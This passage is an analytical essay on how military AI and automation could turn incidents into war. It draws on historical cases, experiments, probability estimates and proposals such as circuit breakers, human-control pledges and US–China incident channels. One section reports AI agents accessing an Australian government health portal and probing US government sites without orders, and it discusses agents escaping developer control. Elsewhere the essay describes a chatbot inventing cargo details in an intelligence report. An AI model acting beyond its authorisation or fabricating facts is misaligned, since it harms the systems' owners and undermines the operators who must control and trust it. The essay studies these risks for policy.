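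Public reaction in China to CNN's story was mild. Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* quotes Shen Yi, a specialist in internet governance at Fudan University, who called for mechanisms to stop technical failures from turning into security crises. He thought China and the United States could do this without sharing algorithms or sensitive data. But he was commenting months after the event, on a boarding that never happened. Chinese commentators would probably have reacted less calmly to live pictures of armed Americans on the ship's deck.

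### Bad data and ignored warnings

The senators' letter also mentions an American strike on Minab, Iran. The strike hit a school in February and killed nearly 200 children and adults, according to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). The senators cite reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data.

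CNN had reported earlier that commanders disregarded a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If that is correct, the Minab strike was a different kind of failure from the one involving the ship, where people failed to notice that the chatbot had invented a fact about the cargo. A more accurate AI model might have prevented the chatbot's error, but it would have done little to stop commanders from disregarding a warning.

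The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career for two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, so that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. An armed force that buys software to choose targets faster may therefore have fewer people able to check the results.

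### Who trusts the machine

Automation bias is an obvious explanation for the analyst's mistake. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. Participants had to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system and others with advice from a human analyst. This let the researchers compare how willing people were to follow each kind of advice, and relate that willingness to how much they knew about AI.

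People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The Pentagon plans to give AI tools to about three million soldiers and civilian employees. Many of them will go from knowing almost nothing about AI to knowing a little, the level at which the experiment found the most misplaced trust. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts who are used to the tools may be more inclined to believe them. Horowitz and Kahn's findings suggest that people need to learn more about how the tools fail, because daily use alone may teach them only that the answers are usually good.

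Participants in the experiment were members of the public making quick choices without real consequences. Professional analysts have training, colleagues and a reputation to protect, which could make them more careful, but they also have deadlines and superiors who want results.

Automation bias explains the analyst's behaviour better than the commanders'. The commanders apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so they were trusting a familiar type of document. Teaching them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless they could tell from the report that AI was involved.

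### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew used Aegis, a system that combines radar data and displays the position, speed and identity of nearby aircraft. Crew members told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. But the system's recordings showed that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code.

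The US Navy's investigation concluded that the equipment had worked and that the crew had misread it under stress. They expected an attack and unconsciously interpreted the data to fit one. One sailor had picked up a military code, which probably came from a different aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The large screens did not show altitude, so somebody had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The airliner was in the air for only about seven minutes.

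The crew of the *Vincennes* erred by not believing the ship's computer, which had the right information. That is closer to the opposite of automation bias, though people often cite the case as an example of it. A system that identified aircraft by itself might have saved the airliner if it had given more weight to the altitude and the civilian code than to the stray military signal.

Patriot missile batteries made the reverse error during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a battery classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was apparently not working. On 2 April another battery tracked an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot destroyed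 a Patriot battery's radar after his instruments indicated that a hostile radar had locked on to him. Nobody was hurt, but two automated identifications had brought friendly forces close to shooting at each other.

A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that Iraq fired only a handful of missiles at the areas the Patriots protected, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Since many batteries could observe the same flight, there were possibly millions of chances for a Patriot to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile. At an error rate of one in a million, three million such chances would produce three mistakes on average. A system can therefore pass every realistic test and still kill friendly pilots in a war.

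Shortage of time contributed to the errors in 1988 and 2003, since a crew that waited might have been hit. It is a weaker excuse for the report about the Chinese ship. A cargo ship travels at perhaps 30 or 40 kilometres an hour and cannot easily hide, so the analyst could have spent an afternoon checking the manifest without losing track of the ship. If pressure for speed caused the mistake, it came from how the organisation worked, and the organisation could reduce it.

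Britain, an ally, treated the loss of the Tornado as an accident, but many Iranians, including senior officials, believed that the United States had shot down the airliner on purpose. American officials made this worse by wrongly saying at first that the airliner had been descending and was outside the civilian air corridor. A government that explains an accident within hours is likely to repeat the errors that caused it, and a rival will later remember them as lies.

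### Agents that act without an order

In every case so far, an official chose to act on a machine's output or had put the machine in a position to fire. AI agents, which are systems that choose their own actions as they work through a task in many stages, can also do things nobody asked for. In 2026, agents under development at the American company OpenAI entered an Australian government health portal and probed US government sites.

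These incidents show that an agent can reach a foreign government's systems without any government ordering it to. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of war, because Australia is an American ally with little reason to suspect that Washington was attacking its health service, and the United States is OpenAI's own country. The rest of this section extrapolates from these incidents to a case that nobody has documented, in which an agent from one country enters a rival's military network.

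If an American company's agent did this in China, the defenders would first see connections from rented computers, which anybody could have hired. If they traced the connections to the company, they would still have to decide whether it was acting for the American government. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military networks. Some of the connections ran through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been advising them. An agent that used computers in several countries could leave an equally misleading trail, even if nobody meant to deceive the investigators.

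The defenders would also want to know the purpose of the intrusion. The political scientist Ben Buchanan has argued that purpose is hard to determine even when people are responsible, because spying on a network and preparing to sabotage it begin with the same steps. A state that breaks into a rival's network only to protect itself may therefore look as if it is preparing an attack, a problem Buchanan calls the cybersecurity dilemma. An unordered action has no human purpose to discover. The agent's records might show which task it was pursuing, but a rival would have to trust that the company had not altered them. The company would also be reluctant to share them, since they could reveal how to get into other networks.

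Washington might truthfully deny ordering the intrusion, but the denial's value as evidence depends on how often guilty governments also deny responsibility. Suppose one intrusion in five is an accident, and innocent governments always deny responsibility.

| Share of deliberate intruders who also claim an accident | Chance that a government claiming an accident is telling the truth |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 71 per cent |
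| 75 per cent | 25 per cent |

In the second case the denial hardly matters, because the victim would already have put the chance of an accident at 20 per cent. Real accidents also help states that lie, because once everybody knows that agents sometimes escape their developers' control, a state that deliberately attacked a network can more believably blame an agent.

In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had relied on an outdated map and thought the building was a Yugoslav arms agency. Chinese leaders rejected this explanation, partly because they doubted that such a capable military could make such a simple mistake. An AI company that advertises how capable its agents are might meet the same disbelief if it said that an agent had acted by mistake.

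A government would be easier to believe if it reported the intrusion before the victim found it. A spy would want to stay hidden, so an early report is good evidence of an accident. The US–China channel for AI incidents, announced in September 2026, could carry such a message. But the government cannot report an intrusion that the company hasn't noticed or hasn't told it about. If the victim discovers the intrusion first, an American official who truthfully says he knows nothing about it may have to correct himself a week later, when the company finishes its investigation.

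However, governments constantly break into each other's networks, and the victims seldom respond with force. In 2015 the United States discovered that intruders had taken the personal records of more than 20 million people from its personnel office. American officials suspected China, but the United States did not retaliate militarily. Most intrusions that an AI made without orders would probably look similar to the victim, which would repair the damage and complain.

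An intrusion into a missile-warning or nuclear command network would be more dangerous, particularly during a crisis. The defenders might suspect somebody was trying to blind them before an attack, and they could have only minutes to decide what the intrusion meant. The company would probably need far longer to find out what its agent had done.

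## Why most incidents do not lead to war

The United States did not go to war over the theft of its personnel records, and most clashes between hostile states also end without war. Ships collide, aircraft stray over borders and soldiers shoot at the wrong people, and the governments complain, apologise or say nothing. Some historians even argue that no war has ever begun by accident. If they are right, an unforeseen event cannot start a war unless some government is willing to fight.

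### Whether wars begin by accident

Evan Luard, a British politician and scholar of international relations, surveyed nearly six centuries of wars in *War in International Society* (1986) and could not find one that began without at least one side intending it. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey reached the same view in *The Causes of War* (1973). *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the 2025 edition, quotes him as saying that "no wars are unintended or 'accidental'". Blainey thinks leaders intend to fight but fail to foresee how long and bloody the war will be, since most of them expect to win.

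*The problem with accidental war* (Quackenbush, 2023) criticizes theories of deterrence, bargaining and spirals for still relying on accidental war, although modern research traces its most famous example, the First World War, to deliberate choices. The early nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie thought in *Escalation and Nuclear Option* that governments could usually tell an accidental outbreak of fighting from a deliberate attack, and so had less reason to fear uncontrolled escalation. The historian Hal Brands, drawing on Trachtenberg, gives the simpler reason that countries tend to avoid war when neither really wants it.

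Pottinger and Turpin (2024), two former White House officials, believe the idea of accidental war is harmful. If Taiwan and the United States worry too much about starting a war by mistake, they may act so tentatively that they no longer deter China.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an accident. Luard asked whether anyone intended war when it broke out. By that test, a government that mistakes an exercise for an attack and strikes first has started a deliberate war. So has either side in Schelling's waiting game if it attacks only out of fear of the other. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) accepted that decisions, not accidents, cause wars, but pointed out that an accident can trigger the decision. He wanted nuclear forces that would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights started to flash.

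A more useful test is whether the war would have happened without the incident, but Luard's survey does not show this. The survey also covers only wars in which somebody still had to give an order after the incident. Automatic retaliation may not need that order, so the absence of accidental wars in the past is weak evidence about whether it could start one.

CNAS (2024), an American defence research institute, takes the more moderate position that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that rivals often find a way out of a crisis. The Diplomat's *North Korea and the Fallacy of Accidental Wars* (2013) lists conditions that make such wars more likely, including poor communication between rivals, cultural misunderstanding and leaders who put domestic politics before foreign policy. The individual cases show how much the outcome depended on these conditions and on the time available.

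### Trawlers in the North Sea, 1904

On the night of 21 October 1904, Russia's Baltic Fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan. Its officers had heard rumours of Japanese torpedo boats in the area, and near the Dogger Bank they mistook fishing boats from Hull for torpedo boats and opened fire. The Russians sank one boat, killed two fishermen and also hit their own ships.

Britain was Japan's ally, and British newspapers were furious. British cruisers shadowed the Russians, and other warships prepared to stop them if London gave the order. But the government did not hear of the attack until the trawlers got home nearly two days later, and the Russian fleet then spent several days in a Spanish port. Ministers knew who had fired, but not why, because the Russian admiral insisted he had seen torpedo boats.

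By 28 October the two governments had agreed to an international inquiry. A commission of admirals found no evidence of torpedo boats, and Russia paid compensation. Neither government had much to gain from a war, and Russia was already losing another one. France was Russia's ally and had just settled its colonial disputes with Britain, so it urged both sides to compromise. Because news and ships travelled slowly, they had time to do this while British forces were ready to fight.

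### A spy plane over Cuba, 1962

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed the pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Moscow had not authorised the attack, but nobody in Washington knew that. Several of President John F. Kennedy's advisers thought it was a deliberate Soviet escalation.

Four days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed in principle that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. When news of the shootdown reached them that afternoon, Kennedy decided to wait. He said that the United States should bomb the air-defence sites if they fired on more planes, and that evening his brother Robert warned the Soviet ambassador of the danger. The next morning the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would remove the nuclear missiles from Cuba.

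Brodie's assumption failed here, since the Americans could not tell an unauthorised act from an ordered one. Kennedy avoided war without knowing which it was, because he wanted a settlement and believed it was still possible. He needed the few hours he had to set aside a response that his government had already planned. If software had carried out that plan, American bombs might have killed Soviet soldiers the same afternoon. Soviet forces on the island had tactical nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about.

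### A drone near Iran, 2019

Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk surveillance drone on 20 June 2019. The United States said the drone had been over international waters, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile sites, then cancelled them at the last minute, most of a day after the shootdown. He said he had learned that the strikes would kill about 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States launched a cyberattack instead.

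According to The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022), Iran's shootdown of the aircraft did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, quotes Trump as saying that a crew on board "would have made a big, big difference". His explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because a president who cancels a strike wants a reason that does not make him look weak, and Trump had promised voters fewer wars in the Middle East. His restraint also did not settle the dispute, since the United States was at war with Iran in spring 2026.

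### A stray missile in Pakistan, 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. The missile spent less than four minutes over Pakistan, so the air-defence officers who tracked it had almost no time to identify it, but Pakistan's leaders had much longer to decide on a reply.

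Pakistani officials knew that India had fired a single missile, that it had not exploded, and that nothing else suggested an attack, but India had not yet explained the launch. Pakistan made the incident public the next day, and a day later India admitted that it had fired the missile by mistake. India at first blamed a technical malfunction, then dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

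The missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 did not start a war because it did little damage and arrived in a quiet period, when an isolated launch was more likely to be a mistake than an attack. In May 2025, when the two countries were firing missiles at each other, Pakistani officers would have had good reason to think the same missile was part of an attack. It could also have carried a live warhead and killed people. Pakistan's restraint in 2022 is therefore poor evidence of what it would do in a crisis.

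### Shots at the Marco Polo Bridge, 1937

The clash at the Marco Polo Bridge, outside Beijing, best supports the argument about fragile peace. On the night of 7 July 1937, Japanese troops on exercise near the bridge heard shots, and one of their soldiers was missing at roll call. The Japanese demanded to search the nearby town of Wanping, the Chinese garrison refused, and fighting started before dawn. By then the missing soldier had returned unhurt. Historians still do not know who fired the first shots.

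Local commanders agreed on a truce on 11 July. On the same day the Japanese cabinet announced that it would send reinforcements, and the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, was moving troops north. Heavy fighting resumed in late July and reached Shanghai in August, and the war lasted eight years.

Many Chinese historians call the clash a pretext. In 1931 Japanese officers had blown up a section of railway, blamed China for it and conquered Manchuria, and Japan had been extending its control over northern China ever since. The Japanese historian Ikuhiko Hata disagrees and thinks Chinese soldiers probably fired the first shots without a plan. The American historian James Crowley found that senior officers in Tokyo wanted a local settlement, partly because they were more worried about the Soviet Union.

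Even if Hata and Crowley are right that the shots were an accident, the war was not accidental. It is better described as inadvertent escalation, because both governments sent more troops after the local truce, each fearing that giving way would encourage further demands. Japan's expansion might well have led to war over another incident, though perhaps later and elsewhere.

### A false report to Egypt, 1967

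In mid-May 1967, Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel had massed ten or more brigades on its border with Syria and was about to attack. The report was false. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved troops into Sinai and sent his chief of staff, Muhammad Fawzi, to Syria to check. Fawzi found no sign of the Israeli brigades.

Nasser carried on and told United Nations peacekeepers to leave. On 22 May he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel had long said it would treat such a closure as an act of war, and it attacked Egypt on 5 June.

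Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union passed on the report. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue that Soviet leaders wanted to provoke a war, but most historians doubt this. Some think that Soviet leaders believed the report, and others think they hoped it would lead Egypt to frighten Israel and so protect Syria.

They also disagree about how much the report mattered to Nasser. Brands denies that the war was inadvertent, because Egyptian leaders knew the danger when they mobilised and blockaded the straits. Nasser also knew from Fawzi that the report was false before he took his most provocative steps. But he might never have sent the army into Sinai without the report, and once the army was there, he could not easily withdraw it without humiliation. Other Arab governments had already mocked him for hiding behind the UN peacekeepers. Scheideler (2013), in *Inadvertent War*, argues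 that wars of this kind, which grow out of a crisis although neither side wanted war, are rare but do happen.

The crises of 1937 and 1967 each lasted about three weeks before full-scale fighting began, and officials exposed the false report of 1967 within days. Lack of time therefore explains little about either war. Leaders kept escalating because they thought backing down would hurt them more than continuing, or because the incident gave them a chance to get something they wanted.

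### What a record without war can prove

Suppose that 20 serious incidents have passed without a war, and that each had the same chance, p, of starting one. The highest value of p that is compatible with this record at 95 per cent confidence solves

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent. At that rate, a run of 20 incidents without war would still happen one time in 20. The true chance could be far lower, or even zero, but the record alone does not show this.

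A much smaller chance can still be dangerous. If each incident has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a war, and ten happen each year, the chance of at least one war in 30 years is

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26 per cent

At the same rate, there would be a 98 per cent chance that none of the first 20 incidents led to war, and leaders would conclude from them that such incidents are safe.

| Incidents without a war | Highest chance per incident compatible with the record |
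|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At ten incidents a year, it would take 300 years without a war to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of an incident leading to war was below 0.1 per cent.

These calculations assume that incidents are independent. Real incidents come in clusters, and the same leaders handle many of them. In the extreme case where all ten incidents in a year turn out the same way, 30 years contain only 30 separate chances of war, and the total risk falls from 26 to 3 per cent. But one incident can also make the next more dangerous. If Kennedy had lost a second U-2 on the same day, he would have found it harder to wait.

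The calculations also wrongly assume that incidents are comparable. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), crises between nuclear powers differ in how much either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first, and in how well leaders can control escalation. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett) therefore uses 14 separate but related scenarios instead of one overall rate. Suppose that 270 of the 300 incidents happen in quiet times and each have a 0.01 per cent chance of starting a war, while 30 happen in severe crises and each have a 1 per cent chance. The total risk is about 28 per cent, but the 270 ordinary incidents alone would produce a risk of less than 3 per cent. A government could then learn very little about the next severe crisis from hundreds of harmless border violations.

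The share of incidents that led to war depends on how historians classify the cases. If they add the events of 1937 and 1967 to 20 incidents that ended peacefully, 2 in 22, or 9 per cent, led to war. If they leave out both events as pretexts, none of the remaining 20 did. Neither figure is a good estimate, because the cases are not a random sample. A sound estimate would have to select incidents by what happened in the first hours, regardless of how they ended.

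The idea that each incident has some chance of starting a war fits the coin-toss view of war in *War Is in the Error Term*. Luard and Blainey could reply that this chance depends more on the leaders than on the incident, and is close to zero when nobody wants to fight. The two views are compatible if the chance rises with hostility.

### When the loss is only a machine

Automation might make an incident less likely to lead to war by replacing people who could die in it. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, but the two countries did not go to war with each other.

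Lin-Greenberg tested this difference in seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a plane whose four crew members had all died.

| | Drone lost | Crewed aircraft lost |
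|---|---|---|
| Teams that recommended military strikes | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Teams that expressed a wish to punish Katunia | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

One drone team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The players joked about sending Katunia a bill, but most worried about looking weak, and they proposed protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. After the crew's deaths, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off", and two of the three teams were ready to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

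There were only seven games, but all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft favoured strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, random assignment would have put all three teams that favoured strikes in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Because the crew died in the crewed games, Lin-Greenberg could not tell whether teams were responding to the presence of a crew or to the deaths, so he also surveyed 158 officers. They favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived. All the officers were American, however, and in a real crisis elected leaders would make the decision with the public watching.

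According to *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025), the same calming effect comes with more frequent conflict, because leaders use drones on missions they would not risk with a crew. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a drone because they expected little retaliation. If drones tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each would lead to war, the overall risk would rise by about half.

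The Predator in these games was also not autonomous, and people decided how to respond to its loss. They stayed calm because they weighed the loss of a machine against the people a strike would kill. Software that counts lost aircraft would treat the drone and the crewed plane alike unless someone programmed it to distinguish them. The result therefore supports putting fewer people in the line of fire, but not automating the response.

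### How officials treat a rival with AI

CSIS objected in its report on the 2023 crisis games that nobody had properly tested the claim that AI makes crises less stable. Earlier work consisted of literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames meant to illustrate the problem. Later studies of LLM advisers, including one by some of the same researchers, tested this claim only partly because they measured what models recommend, not what leaders do.

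The 29 players in the CSIS games each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They advised the fictional Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other was told only that they were unknown. Everything else was the same. Over three rounds, Purple moved from a diplomatic crisis to a limited missile strike, and then to a large conventional attack that also hit Green's satellites and early-warning radars.

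The two groups chose similar strategies and did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Players looked for diplomatic contacts and tried to slow the crisis down, and some wanted to disrupt Purple's decision software to give people on both sides more time.

In the third round, though, players who did not know what Purple's AI could do chose significantly more aggressive conventional attacks. They wanted to make up for not knowing with a stronger show of force. In the first round, 60 per cent of their choices were moderately forceful moves that tested the rival, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. Secrecy about AI may therefore increase the danger, even if AI itself does not alarm officials.

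The experiment was too small to rule out large effects. If uncertainty about AI doubled the share of players who chose an aggressive response, from 30 to 60 per cent, an ordinary statistical test with about 15 players in each group would miss the difference more often than not. No group faced a rival without AI, so the games tested the effect of what players knew about a rival's AI, not the effect of AI itself. CSIS calls for more players, more levels of AI and more participants from outside the United States.

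Purple's moves followed a script, so the games could not produce a loop of automatic responses. CSIS suggests that software trained on past crises would predict peace, because wars are rare. That is a good reason to hope for peaceful forecasts, but they would not affect a weapon that fires according to a fixed rule.

### Which restraints depend on time

| What held the crisis back | Cases | What automation could change |
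|---|---|---|
| A leader set aside a planned response | U-2, 1962 | Software would carry out the plan unless it had to wait for approval |
| A leader cancelled an approved strike | Global Hawk, 2019 | Weapons could already have reached their targets |
| Governments waited for an explanation | Dogger Bank, 1904; Indian missile, 2022 | The reply could come before the apology |
| The incident killed nobody | Global Hawk, 2019; Indian missile, 2022 | Uncrewed forces could make such incidents more common, but a rule might ignore the difference |
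| Neither government wanted a war | All four | Leaders would still not want one, but might already have deaths to answer for |

The U-2 case most strongly supports the warning about automation, because Kennedy's government had already chosen the response that he then refused to order. The Global Hawk case provides the next strongest support, although a president who disliked the idea of war might never have approved an automatic strike. In 2022, Pakistan needed only enough time to see that the missile had not exploded. A rule requiring an explosion before any retaliation would have kept the peace just as human judgment did.

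Leaders who want to avoid war need time to act on that wish. Automation could take that time away from governments that would have chosen peace. Automation would have mattered much less in 1937 or 1967, when leaders had weeks to stop escalating but did not.

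## Measures that slow escalation

Kennedy in 1962 and Trump in 2019 each had at least a few hours to reject a response that their own side had planned. Governments can try to secure that kind of time before a crisis starts. They can build delays into their weapons, reserve some decisions for people, open lines of communication with rivals, agree on rules and check their software more carefully. Most of these measures are older than AI, so they have already been tried in markets, at sea or during the Cold War.

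### Delay

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far. American exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987, and under current rules a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops trading for 15 minutes. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening. A breaker does not help if its threshold is too high. During the crash of 6 May 2010, the market-wide breaker did not operate because it required a 10 per cent fall and prices began to recover just short of that. A five-second halt that applied to only one type of contract may have ended the crash.

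A circuit breaker can also cause the panic it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China's exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Many traders rushed to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices towards the threshold. On 7 January trading ended within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule after four days of use. Commanders might similarly rush to fire if they expected a pause to prevent them from firing later.

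A state can build automatic stops into its own weapons without anyone else's agreement. A 2023 Pentagon directive required autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they could not, they had to stop or get input from an operator before continuing.

No two rivals are known to have agreed on a shared circuit breaker that would trigger a pause in fighting. They would have to define what starts the pause, such as a third exchange of fire within ten minutes, and each would need to verify that the other had stopped. Missiles already in flight would still land, and a unit whose radio was jammed might never receive the order to pause.

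The pause could also favour the attacker. Suppose one side's drones destroy 30 of the other's 100 in the first minute, before the pause begins. The attacker keeps its gain, and the victim cannot reply while the attacker's drones are on the ground recharging. If this raised the value of striking first in the waiting game from 3 to 3.5, each side could tolerate only a 20 per cent chance of the other striking, down from 33 per cent. Longer pauses have the same problem. Both sides brought in weapons during a four-week truce in the Arab–Israeli war of 1948, but Israel gained more from the truce and went on the offensive when the fighting resumed.

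A breaker that stopped attacks but left defences running would reduce this advantage, because the victim could still shoot down a second wave. It should also let forces stand down at once, because late restraint made a stable rivalry unstable in the delay calculation.

### Human decision

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment in 2022, but such commitments differ in scope.

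| Commitment | What stays with people |
|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, according to the US Treasury secretary | "Major" military actions of any kind |

The Biden–Xi wording does not cover AI advice. A president could rely on AI for the warning, the list of targets and the recommended reply, as long as he gave the order himself. The 2022 wording also covers the work that informs a decision, but if an officer forwarded a program's assessment without reading it, that might still count as human involvement.

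Outsiders also cannot verify any of these promises. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they could not tell from visiting a launch centre whether its software could send the launch order by itself, and the state could change the software after they left. A pledge may still have some effect inside a government, because officials who oppose an automatic launch system can cite it.

Physical locks are harder to get around than promises. In 1962 the United States decided to fit its nuclear weapons in Europe with devices, later known as permissive action links, that prevent a weapon from working until somebody enters a code. A program without the code cannot set off the weapon, even if its assessment of a situation is badly wrong. But the lock does not protect against a leader who believes a false warning and supplies the code.

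The newest commitment is also the vaguest. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always take part in launching a major military operation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that AI should always remain under human control but does not mention military operations.

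Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. If an operation involved 500 strikes in an hour, a commander who had to confirm each one would have about seven seconds per strike, hardly enough to read the target's name. A single approval for the whole operation would leave all 500 choices to the software.

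In September, experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had proposed more precise measures. According to BOL News, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only people to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggested similar limits that would also protect energy, finance and health care. He wants both governments to adopt one definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both could claim to have it while allowing their machines very different degrees of autonomy.

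These proposals cover the area where automation speeds up decisions most, and a target whose loss could make a government fear a disarming strike. They would do less about an agent that entered such a network without being told to. Neither government has adopted them.

### Communication

American and Soviet warships harassed each other throughout the 1960s. They cut across each other's paths, aimed guns and sometimes collided, as the American destroyer *Walker* did with two Soviet ships on successive days in May 1967. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea that required their ships to keep clear of each other, signal before manoeuvring, and stop simulating attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review the incidents since their last meeting.

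US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents had become far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Some of the improvement may have come from better political relations in 1972, although the annual meetings continued when relations worsened again. The agreement did not cover everything. In March 1984 a submerged Soviet submarine collided with the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

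The agreement worked partly because it regulated acts that the other captain could see, such as aiming guns at his ship. States could write similar rules for drones, for example a minimum distance from crewed ships and a signal that identifies an aircraft as uncrewed. They could then check each other's compliance without seeing the drones' code. A person would still need to be available to answer the radio when a drone came too close.

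China and the United States have consulted on safety at sea since 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014. Their officers met again in Shanghai in November 2026 to discuss unsafe encounters, two weeks after separate talks in Washington on crisis communications. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two militaries are still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and that differing views within the American administration have slowed it.

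Hotlines can help after something has gone wrong. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate. Soviet officers who saw the aircraft might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the Six-Day War.

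A government can refuse to answer a hotline. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused the call. A government may stay silent to show anger, or because its officials do not yet know what happened and are afraid of saying something wrong.

Under Jiang's proposal for a military hotline on AI incidents, officials could say that an operation was accidental, that nobody had authorised it, or that they were still investigating. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by requiring each country to notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. An early message that admits uncertainty may be more useful than a confident explanation that later proves wrong.

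The US and Chinese governments chose a different channel. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a communication line for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the first round of that dialogue had taken place within the trade talks, in a statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials may find it easier to keep talking during a military dispute, but they do not command the forces that would need to stand down.

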